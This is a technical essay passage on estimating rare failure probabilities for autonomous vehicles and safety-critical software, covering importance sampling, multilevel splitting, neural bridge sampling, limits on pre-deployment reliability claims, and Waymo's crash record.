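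$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The tester can therefore compute the weight without knowing how the system works inside.

Take the earlier example of the car in sun glare, which crashes on 1 trip in 10,000. Glare has probability 0.01 and persists with probability 0.5, and the camera's two misses have probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose the proposal raises the chance of glare to 0.5 and the chance that it persists to 0.9. The car now crashes in 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.9% of simulated trips. Each crash has the weight

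$$w = \frac{0.01}{0.5}\times\frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.011,$$

and 0.009 × 0.011 gives back 10⁻⁴. The camera's error rates do not appear in the weight, because the proposal didn't change them.

In the method of Delecki and colleagues, called SPAIS, small neural networks read the state and output the mean and spread of the next disturbance. Training aims to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(x_{t,n}\mid s_{t,n})$$

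over $N$ failing trajectories. A proposal that gives almost no density to some of these failures pays a large penalty, which encourages it to cover them all.

At the start there are no failing trajectories to train on. SPAIS keeps a set of trajectories and gradually replaces them with more useful ones. It scores each trajectory by its weight times a smooth factor,

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(f-\gamma)/\beta}},$$

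which is close to 1 for a clear failure and close to 0 for a clearly safe run. With $\beta$ = 0.01, a run that misses failure by 0.01 gets a factor of 0.27, and one that misses by 0.05 gets 0.007. A new trajectory with a higher score always replaces the old one. If its score is a third of the old one's, it replaces it with probability one third. The networks then train on the updated set, and all the simulated runs count towards the final estimate.

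Delecki and colleagues compared four methods on four systems, giving each method ten trials of 50,000 runs. The cross-entropy version used here applies the same proposal at every step, whatever the state. The policy-gradient method, an earlier one, trains its proposal by reinforcement learning. The last four columns give the average size of the error relative to a reference value from ten million Monte Carlo runs.

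| System | Failure probability | Random inputs | Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | Policy gradient | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car and pedestrian at a crosswalk | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 500 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,200 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

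The F-16 result is the most impressive, because that system has the most random inputs and the ordinary cross-entropy method did worse on it than Monte Carlo. After training, the proposal increased the error in the aircraft's roll reading just before the controller began to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre. Monte Carlo would need about 1.5 million runs to reach a relative error of 10% on this system.

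The pendulum's 6% is inexact because the reference value comes from ten million Monte Carlo runs with only about 196 falls, which leaves that value uncertain by about 7%. For aircraft collision avoidance, the lead over the cross-entropy method is small compared with the variation between trials. All four systems are research simulations, and none includes a camera image or a complete driving program.

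### Multilevel splitting

Splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. It sets levels $L_1 > L_2 > \dots > L_K = \gamma$ for the safety measure, with $L_0 = \infty$, and multiplies the conditional probabilities:

$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\big(f(X)\le L_k \mid f(X)\le L_{k-1}\big).$$

For the pendulum, the first factor might be the chance that the rod tilts past 0.2 rad, and the second might be the chance that it tilts past 0.3 rad given that it passes 0.2 rad.

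Drawing runs that satisfy each condition is difficult. In Norden and colleagues' version, the tester draws $N$ runs from $P_0$, ranks them by $f$ and sets the next level so that a chosen share falls below it. The tester then discards the runs above the level and replaces them with copies of those below. Next, the method moves each copy by Markov chain Monte Carlo. It makes a small random change to the disturbances, simulates the result and keeps the changed run only if its score stays below the level. A further acceptance rule, based on $P_0$, keeps likely disturbances more common than unlikely ones. After several such moves, the copies should resemble fresh draws from $P_0$ restricted to runs below the level.

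Suppose $p$ = 10⁻⁶. Six stages with a conditional probability of 0.1 each multiply to 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 samples, the relative variance of one stage is $(1-0.1)/(0.1\times1{,}000) = 0.009$. If the samples are independent, the relative variances add up approximately, so

$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{6\times0.009} = \sqrt{0.054} \approx 23\%.$$

Plain Monte Carlo would need $1/(10^{-6}\times0.054)$, or about 18.5 million runs, for the same precision.

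Splitting takes more than the 6,000 runs in this calculation, because every move between stages is also a simulation. The first stage takes 1,000 runs, and 900 copies must move at each of the five transitions. With ten moves per copy, the total is 1,000 + 5 × 900 × 10 = 46,000 runs, about 400 times fewer than Monte Carlo. If each copy needs 100 moves to become nearly independent, the total is 451,000 runs, about 41 times fewer than Monte Carlo. With too few moves, the last stage consists of near-copies of a few early runs, and the real error exceeds 23%.

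Splitting's advantage over Monte Carlo grows as failures become rarer. At $p$ = 10⁻⁹, splitting needs nine stages and, with ten moves per copy, 73,000 runs for a relative error of about 28%. Monte Carlo needs about 12 billion runs for the same error. In general, according to Norden and colleagues, the relative variance of splitting grows with $\log(1/p)$, while that of Monte Carlo grows with $1/p$.

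If a simulator can save its complete state and restart from it, splitting does not need the small changes to old disturbances. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes a scheme that stores a checkpoint when a run reaches a level and continues from it. For example, if a pendulum reaches 0.3 rad, the tester can restart it many times from that moment with new pushes.

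### OpenPilot

Norden and colleagues used splitting in their 2019 test of OpenPilot. They counted a run as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 s, and estimated that this happened in about 1 in 10,000 runs, or once every 1,250 simulated miles. Plain Monte Carlo would need about a million runs, or 125,000 simulated miles, to measure that rate to within 10%.

The researchers started splitting with 450 runs and repeated the procedure seven times. For failures at the 0.1 s threshold, the variance of splitting was up to ten times lower than that of Monte Carlo with the same number of simulations. Monte Carlo worked better for events more common than about 1 in 1,000.

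Norden and colleagues reached the paper's headline claim, a saving of two orders of magnitude, by also training a normalizing flow on the failures that splitting had found. This network transforms normally distributed random numbers into more complicated samples through reversible steps, which let the tester calculate each sample's density and therefore its importance weight. Runs drawn from the flow failed about 1,000 times as often as Monte Carlo runs, and the variance of the estimate was about 100 times lower. The comparison gave Monte Carlo extra runs to match those that splitting had used, so it is fairer than the one in the highway test.

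The check on the rate itself is weaker because the reference value came from about 160,000 plain runs. Those runs would contain only about 16 failures, so the reference value is uncertain by roughly 25%.

### What neural bridge sampling changes

Splitting treats a run just above a level in the same way as one far above it and makes no use of the direction in which $f$ falls. Sinha and colleagues designed neural bridge sampling to use this information. It replaces each hard level with a smooth penalty on safe runs:

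$$\rho_k(x) = p_0(x)\,e^{-\beta_k \max(0,\,f(x)-\gamma)}.$$

At $\beta_0 = 0$ this is the environment distribution. As $\beta_k$ rises, every safe run loses weight, while failing runs are unaffected. A run scoring 2 above the threshold keeps 14% of its density at $\beta$ = 1 and 0.25% at $\beta$ = 3. The method chooses each new $\beta$ automatically so that the distributions of neighbouring stages overlap.

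The penalty has a slope, so the moves between stages can follow it. Neural bridge sampling does this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the current disturbances as the position of a ball on a landscape. The landscape is low where $P_0$ gives high density and where $f$ is close to failure. Each move gives the ball a random push and lets it roll, which takes it further toward low ground than changes that ignore the slope would. This requires the gradient of $f$, from the simulator or from an approximate model of it.

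Following only the gradient would spoil the estimate, because the samples would no longer represent any known distribution and nobody could weight them correctly. Sinha and colleagues illustrate this with a two-input test function, where plain gradient descent squeezes a cloud of samples onto two lines. The rolling ball avoids this problem because its motion preserves volume.

The method also estimates the change from one stage to the next differently. If $Z_k$ is the total weight of stage $k$, the bridge estimate uses samples from both neighbours:

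$$\frac{Z_k}{Z_{k-1}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{k-1}\big[\sqrt{\rho_k/\rho_{k-1}}\,\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{k}\big[\sqrt{\rho_{k-1}/\rho_k}\,\big]}.$$

Suppose half of the runs in the earlier stage keep their full density in the next, and the other half keep a quarter. The total weight falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. The numerator is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. In the new stage, the first group makes up 80% of the runs, so the denominator is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, and 0.75/1.2 is again 0.625. The estimate of $p$ is the product of the ratios for all the stages and the share of the last stage's runs that fail.

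The "neural" part is a normalizing flow for each stage, which maps that stage's samples to something close to a standard normal distribution. This makes the stages more alike, so the ratios are more accurate. It also straightens out awkward shapes that would trap the sampler. With $N$ samples, $K$ stages and $T$ moves, the method needs $N(1+KT)$ simulations, plus $2KN$ for the mapping. For 1,000 samples, five stages and ten moves, that is 51,000 simulations, plus 10,000 for the mapping.

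Sinha and colleagues compared the method with Monte Carlo, adaptive splitting and a version of bridge sampling without the flows. In each test, all the methods were allowed the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000. The table gives the squared relative error, averaged over ten trials, so 0.01 corresponds to a typical relative error of 10%.

| Test | Failure probability | Monte Carlo | Splitting | Bridge sampling without flows | Neural bridge sampling |
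|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input function | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1821 | 0.0162 | 0.0514 | 0.0051 |
| MountainCar | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2410 | 0.5424 | 0.3856 | 0.0945 |
| Rocket1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1039 | 0.0325 | 0.0129 | 0.0102 |
| Rocket2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0865 | 0.0151 | 0.0323 | 0.0078 |
| AttentionAgentRacer | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0866 | 1.0211 | 0.9030 | 0.2285 |
| WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9508 | 0.8177 | 0.7837 | 0.1218 |

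For the two racing programs, the figures cover only the variance of the estimates, because the reference values were too uncertain to measure the rest of the error.

Neural bridge sampling had the smallest error in every test, but its advantage over simpler methods depends heavily on the problem. On Rocket1, its typical error was about 10%, compared with 18% for splitting and 105% for Monte Carlo. Bridge sampling without flows was almost as accurate there as neural bridge sampling, but on Rocket2 it was less accurate than splitting. On the racing programs, splitting barely improved on Monte Carlo, and even neural bridge sampling had typical errors of about 48% and 35%.

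On MountainCar, the verified controller with small random starting speeds, splitting did worse than Monte Carlo, with a typical error of 74% compared with 49%. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the irregular, sharply curved shape of the set of failing starts, which makes it hard to explore with small random moves. The test has only two random inputs, so a problem with few inputs can still be hard.

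However, the Monte Carlo error of 0.24 for MountainCar is suspiciously low. With 100,000 runs, the most in the study, the expected squared error is $1/(1.6\times10^{-5}\times10^5)$, or about 0.63, and ten trials would rarely average as low as 0.24. Compared with the expected value, splitting's error of 0.54 looks about equal to Monte Carlo's rather than worse. Either way, splitting did not have the large advantage it had on the rockets.

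None of these methods is worth using for common failures. On the two-input function, the adaptive methods outperformed Monte Carlo only for probabilities below 10⁻³. Splitting also began to help on OpenPilot below 10⁻³.

### Improvements in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has improved all the main techniques, though mostly on problems other than complete autonomous systems. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) combines splitting with the cross-entropy method. The method lowers the threshold in stages and fits several normal proposal distributions at once, so that different proposals can cover different kinds of failure. It also reuses samples from earlier rounds.

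On a two-input function with three separate failure regions, six proposals with 50 samples each per round gave a relative error of 9.8%, or 8.5% with reuse. An earlier method with several cross-entropy proposals had an error of 97%. The failure probability in this test is 3.5 × 10⁻³, which isn't very small. If the method took 12 rounds, as in the paper's illustration, it used 3,600 runs. Plain Monte Carlo would have had an error of about 28% with that many runs, and would have needed about eight times as many to reach 9.8%. All the paper's tests use benchmark functions.

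Renganathan and Booth reduce the number of slow simulations by training a surrogate, a fast statistical model of the safety measure, on the same runs that build the proposal. Some runs always come from the original distribution, but their share shrinks as the surrogate improves. For one two-input function with a failure probability of 9.1 × 10⁻⁵, the estimate settled after about 200 evaluations. Their other tests were a second function, a cantilever beam and the twisting of a shaft, with at most five inputs. A 20-second rocket landing with 100 wind inputs is a much harder problem for this approach.

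Another route to cheaper runs is to use simulators of different accuracy. *A Multilevel Interacting Particle System Method for the estimation of Failure Probabilities* (2026) combines splitting with a sequence of increasingly accurate models. It writes the failure probability under the best model as the probability under the crudest one plus a series of corrections:

$$P(\text{failure in model } L) = P(\text{failure in model } 0) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big[P(\text{failure in model } \ell)-P(\text{failure in model } \ell-1)\big].$$

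Two neighbouring models give different results only for runs close to the boundary between safe and failing. The method concentrates its samples near that boundary because the correction is zero everywhere else.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) gives an error bound for importance sampling that holds for a finite number of runs at a stated confidence level, whereas the usual standard error relies on having enough runs for the average to be approximately normally distributed. The tests include adaptive cruise control and a quadrotor, which are closer to autonomous systems than the benchmark functions are.

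Splitting depends on the score used to measure how close each simulation is to the rare event. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) uses splitting to estimate the probability that the Atlantic overturning circulation starts to collapse. With a naive score, all 100 repetitions of the method died out once the random forcing was weak enough. A score learned from data worked best at every level of forcing tested, though it still fell well short of the theoretical optimum. The estimates extended down to about 10⁻⁸. In a driving test, time to collision serves as the score, and a poorly chosen score could also waste most of the runs.

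Splitting is also used in other engineering fields. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) applies it to network faults such as a lasting loss of service. For driving, *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing research with practitioners' comments, describes a method that learns a distribution of traffic scenarios from real data, then uses splitting to estimate how often a black-box system fails. Practitioners said they already use similar techniques, but named the large number of variables in a scenario as the main limitation.

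In their 2026 test of commercial truck software, Warner and colleagues did not convert the collisions they found into a failure probability.

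## The case against claiming very small failure rates before deployment

Some systems have to fail far less often than the rockets, trucks and racing programs in those experiments. Civil aircraft, for example, are usually required to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation, or one per billion hours. Sceptics doubt that anyone can show that a system meets such a requirement before it enters service, though they don't object to the requirement itself.

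Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend the aircraft requirement as reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They also think software should have to meet numerical requirements wherever the rest of a system does. When they wrote, however, aviation authorities certified software based on whether developers had followed good practice, because they trusted no method of estimating its failure rate. The paper argues that following good practice provides far less evidence than is needed.

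### How much failure-free operation a claim needs

The best result a test can have is no failures at all. Suppose failures occur at random at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, so the chance of seeing none in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $r$, the test must be long enough that a system with rate $r$ would have only a 5% chance of passing:

$$e^{-rt} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

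Under the zero-failure bound, showing a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would need about 34 years.

Butler and Finelli of NASA make a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for a system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. Butler and Finelli add that these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

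A system that meets the requirement can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is half of $r$, it has only a 22% chance of running for $3/r$ hours without a failure. After one failure, the tester needs about $4.7/r$ hours in total to support the same claim.

### How many miles a car would have to drive

For cars, the exposure is usually in miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND research institute, start from the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. The zero-failure bound then requires about 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. These are their figures for three claims, all at 95% confidence:

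| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true rate, if that equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is below the human rate, if the car is 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

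The second claim needs about 96 failures, for the same reason that a Monte Carlo estimate needs about 100 failures for a relative error of 10%. The mileage for the third claim is set to give the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and it depends heavily on how much better the car is. Detecting a 5% reduction in the death rate takes 215 billion miles, while detecting a 50% reduction takes about 1.1 billion by the same formula.

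Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot drive enough test miles to support a claim about deaths or injuries before selling the cars. The death rate from human driving also changes over time (in America it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994), so a car that was safer than human drivers at the start of a long test might not be at the end.

The target for cars is still much easier than the aircraft target. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, or 270 times the aircraft limit. A fleet can collect hundreds of millions of miles, but no foreseeable test fleet will collect billions of failure-free hours.

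### Why repairs and backups don't close the gap

Repairing each fault that testing reveals can take too long to bring a program's failure rate down to a very small value. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement from such repairs in six experimental programs. One program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the time to find the last bug would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

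Testing faster than real time helps, but not enough. Butler and Finelli consider a slow system that receives one input a minute, and assume it can be tested a thousand times faster than it normally runs. Finding the last bug that needs fixing would still take 19 to 66 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults causing frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In data from some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

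A system with backups still needs long tests, because the backups may fail together. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system fails only if at least two versions are wrong at the same time. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will coincide at a rate of around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If they are not independent, the true rate could be 10⁻⁷, and a 100-year test would probably not reveal the difference.

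Experiments give reason to doubt that different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe one in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs and saw many more coincident failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini say one reason is that some inputs are difficult for every version.

The same objection applies to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' plan to support a target of one fatality per billion hours with redundant sensors and about 100,000 hours of driving. If the sensors never failed together in those hours, the zero-failure bound on the rate of joint failures would be 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Any lower figure depends on the sensors failing independently, but heavy spray could blind a camera and a lidar at once.

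### What a software update does to earlier miles

The zero-failure bound assumes that every hour or mile comes from the same system. An update breaks that assumption, even if it repairs a known fault, because it may introduce a new one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can increase the failure rate.

Suppose a fleet drives 250 million miles without a death, installs new software, and drives another 25 million without a death. If all the miles count, the fleet has reached the 275 million it needs to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human rate. If only the new version's miles count, the upper limit on its death rate is 3/(25 million), or 12 per 100 million miles, which is 11 times the human rate.

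How much the miles driven before an update count depends on how sure the engineers are that the update did not make the car less safe. Suppose they are 95% sure that the old version met the benchmark and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, they can be only 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 85% sure that the new version meets it. More driving with the old version cannot raise this above 90%, so the engineers also need evidence from driving the new version. The same problem arises when an unchanged car starts driving in a new city.

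### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-failure bound leaves out everything engineers knew about the car before the test. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* considers this unrealistic, since nobody develops a vehicle without taking many precautions. The contributor and colleagues revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem by asking how much the driving adds to the claims engineers could already make.

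Bayesian inference can answer this by combining a prior belief with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini first show that, under a prior meant to represent complete ignorance, a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without a failure has a $t_0/(t_0+t)$ chance of surviving another $t$ hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. A stronger conclusion needs a stronger prior, but few experts could justify a full prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate.

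Conservative Bayesian inference uses only one or two statements from experts and assumes the worst about everything else. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) begin with an expert who makes a claim about a system but isn't certain of it. Suppose the expert is 99% sure that a machine fails at most once in 100,000 uses. In the worst case, the machine always fails if the expert is wrong, so the overall chance of failure on the next use is about 1%, nearly all of it due to the expert's doubt.

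Operating experience helps because a machine that always fails would have failed already. Zhao and colleagues derived a bound of this kind for their underwater robot. If the experts are sure with probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and the system then runs for an exposure $t$ without a failure, its expected failure rate is below

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\cdot\frac{e^{\varepsilon t-1}}{t}, \qquad t < \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

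The second term covers the possibility that the experts are wrong. A rate much higher than $1/t$ would probably have caused a failure already, and a much lower one would do less harm, so the worst case is a rate of about $1/t$.

The same formula works for miles. Suppose engineers judge that a car causes at most 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, and it then drives without causing one. The table gives the resulting limits on deaths per 100 million miles.

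| Death-free miles | Zero-failure bound, at 95% confidence | Expected rate, engineers 90% sure | Expected rate, engineers 50% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 30 | 0.93 | 4.4 |
| 100 million | 3.0 | 0.57 | 1.1 |

With 90% prior confidence, ten million miles are enough to bring the expected rate below the human 1.09. But an expected rate below the benchmark is a weaker result than 95% confidence that the true rate is below it. If $r$ is the benchmark, the same worst-case reasoning gives

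$$\Pr(\lambda \le r) \;\ge\; \frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon t}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon t} + (1-\theta)e^{-rt}}.$$

The worst case here is a car slightly worse than the benchmark, because failure-free miles do little to rule it out. Ten million such miles raise the engineers' confidence that the car meets the benchmark only from 90% to 90.5%. Reaching 95% takes about 127 million miles, or about 500 million if the engineers start at 50%.

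Justified prior confidence therefore considerably reduces the driving needed, but it doesn't make the aircraft requirement testable. If engineers are 90% sure that a system's rate is below 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, they still need about 830 million failure-free hours to become 95% sure that it is below 10⁻⁹. They also can't use the method to check whether their initial 90% was reasonable.

### Waymo's record on the road

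Driverless fleets now have much more exposure than the test fleets of 2016. Waymo, the robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. These are its crash rates per million miles, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
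| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row implies about three crashes, compared with about 58 at the human rate. With so few crashes, the rate is uncertain, but the upper end of its 95% interval is only about 0.03 per million miles, less than a sixth of the benchmark.

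The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 404, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a prediction of 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of the fleet's injury crashes, though the published totals do not show which vehicle hit the other.

To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers combined police crash records with official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. They counted only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo used, excluding freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drove most. This matters because human crash rates vary greatly by location. The benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix.

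The researchers also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, the benchmark records two crashed vehicles and both drivers' miles. A collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds one crashed vehicle to Waymo's count. Dividing human crashes, rather than crashed vehicles, by the miles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are on this measure.

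Police never hear about many minor crashes, so the researchers raised the any-injury benchmark, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The other benchmarks have no such correction.

Waymo compiles these results itself, but it takes the crashes from reports that federal regulators require, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculations. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. One possible gap is that Waymo leaves out crashes involving another vehicle that never touched its car, even if its car allegedly contributed, because police data also leave out untouched vehicles. Waymo needs the police report to place a crash in the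 most severe category, and it marks the severity as unknown if it cannot get the report.

The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and it doesn't adjust for the time of day. It can show that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver in the same places, but not that they crash less than a sober, attentive driver in a new car.

### Whether the miles support a claim about deaths

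Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, so its table gives no separate death rate. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. Even if nobody had died, the zero-failure upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the national rate. If the three most serious crashes were all fatal, the upper limit on the fatal crash rate would be about 2.9 per 100 million miles. The record therefore doesn't yet support the claim that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

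The national rate is also a poor comparison. It includes rural roads and freeways, and it counts people killed, while Waymo's figures count vehicles in crashes. A fair test would need a benchmark for deaths on the same streets.

A count of zero failures is stronger evidence of safety when the exposure is larger. In a blog post, Waymo reported no serious crashes over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet with the human crash rate would have a 30% chance of the same result. Waymo also had none over 67 million miles in Los Angeles, where human drivers would be expected to have about ten. A fleet with the human crash rate would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of that result.

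The fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week when Waymo wrote the post. At that pace, it would pass 275 million miles within days of the June total, and in about four years it would reach the 1.1 billion miles needed to detect a halving of the death rate. But Waymo approves new software in separate releases, so these totals combine miles driven by different versions. The miles also come from a service already open to the public, so they cannot count as pre-deployment evidence. Kalra and Paddock expected this difficulty and recommended pilot programs, with regulations that change as evidence comes in.

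### Simulation and the burden of proof

Researchers who estimate failure rates reply that simulation can supply the missing exposure. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, agree that testing by mileage alone is impractical, even in a simulator. They build simulated traffic from recorded human driving and use importance sampling to estimate the crash rate. They aim to measure that rate before large-scale deployment, and they want independent testers to do it because companies disclose little about their own procedures.

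Accelerated testing in a driving simulator avoids the zero-failure bound because the tester doesn't have to wait for failures to occur at their natural rate. It also answers one of Butler and Finelli's doubts about such testing, that checking whether a program's output is correct can take longer than producing it, because a collision in a simulator is easy to recognise.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that software often fails because of a particular combination of events, without a gradual build-up of stress. Splitting and similar methods work best when a measure of safety falls steadily as a failure approaches. The distance between two cars shrinks before they collide, but a bug that appears only when two messages arrive in the wrong order may give no such warning.

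Butler and Finelli also warn that a method that works for moderate failure rates may not work for much smaller ones, where nobody can check it. Researchers have checked the estimators against ordinary simulation at probabilities down to about 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ per run, for the lunar lander, which took two billion runs. Checking a probability of 10⁻⁹ with the same precision would take about a trillion.

In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. They argue that the main doubts are then about the equipment that runs the tests and the part that decides whether each result is correct. Testing a driverless car this way means trusting the simulated sensors, roads and drivers.

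Suppose a simulation gives a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits something that makes the true rate 10⁻⁶. The expected rate is then

$$0.99\times10^{-9} + 0.01\times10^{-6} \approx 1.1\times10^{-8},$$

or 11 times the simulated rate. More runs in the same simulator would not reduce it. Engineers would have to compare the simulator with the real machine, and the smaller the rate they want to claim, the less doubt about the simulator they can afford.

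Littlewood and Strigini say they are not setting a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can claim. Evidence can be stronger for a nuclear protection system with a few lines of code than for a national air traffic control system. Where the evidence falls short, designers can add a separate safety mechanism so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s took this approach and never allowed designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. The other choice is to accept a weaker requirement, at least at first, which Littlewood and Strigini regard as a political decision about acceptable risk.

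## Whether the probabilities of real operating conditions can be known

A simulated failure rate holds only for the environment distribution $P_0$, and engineers must decide how often each condition in it occurs. They can learn these probabilities from recorded behaviour, adjust them until the simulation reproduces accident statistics, or specify them as a requirement for the equipment.

### Drivers learned from highway recordings

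O'Kelly and colleagues built the drivers for their 2018 highway test from NGSim, a public set of American traffic recordings. Networks that only copy recorded drivers do badly in unfamiliar situations, so the researchers used generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains two networks against each other. The discriminator estimates the probability $D(s,u)$ that a pair of situation $s$ and action $u$ came from a real recording. The generator drives a simulated car and receives the reward $-\log(1-D)$, which is 2.3 when $D$ is 0.9 and 0.1 when $D$ is 0.1. Because the generator trains in simulation, it also learns from situations that are not in the recordings.

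A single network would give only one style of driving, so the researchers trained several and fitted a normal distribution to the 404 weights in the networks' last layer. The spread of this distribution reflects how much the trained networks differ, which may not match how much real drivers differ. Each simulated run draws one set of weights for all five surrounding vehicles, which makes it hard for the model to produce one reckless driver among four careful ones.

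O'Kelly and colleagues chose the rest of $P_0$ themselves. Vehicles start at between 10 and 20 m/s, and speeds near 15 m/s are the most likely. Under their formula, 2.8% of vehicles start faster than 19 m/s, compared with 10% if all speeds in the range were equally likely. No vehicle starts at a standstill, so the test doesn't cover joining the back of a stationary queue.

The recordings also show people driving among other people. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that such data don't show how people behave around a driverless car. If drivers cut in front of it more often because they expect it to give way, the learned model underestimates how often they cut in. Norden and colleagues, who reused this approach to test OpenPilot, call learning $P_0$ "a challenging open problem".

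### Fitting human errors to crash records

Recordings of ordinary driving contain few crashes, so a driver model can reproduce everyday traffic well and still crash far too often or too rarely. The Driving Intelligence Test, which Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in October 2026, uses accident statistics to correct this error.

The test that Liu and colleagues describe in a May 2025 preprint starts with standard models of how people follow other cars and change lanes. Liu and colleagues explain that drivers in these models never crash by design, so the team added human error. At every time step, each simulated driver has a small probability of overlooking something nearby, such as another vehicle or a red light, for a certain length of time. This can lead to a dangerous cut-in, a failure to yield at a roundabout or a collision at a junction.

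The researchers then adjust the probability of each kind of error until the simulated crashes match the real ones. They use a matrix $A$, where $A_{k,i}$ is the contribution of error $i$ to the frequency of crash type $k$. If they multiply the probability of error $i$ by a factor $I_i$, the predicted frequency of crash type $k$ is

$$\hat R_k = \sum_i A_{k,i}\, I_i.$$

The factors are chosen to minimise the total gap $\sum_k |\hat R_k - R_k|$, where $R_k$ is the real frequency, with each factor kept between 0.5 and 2.

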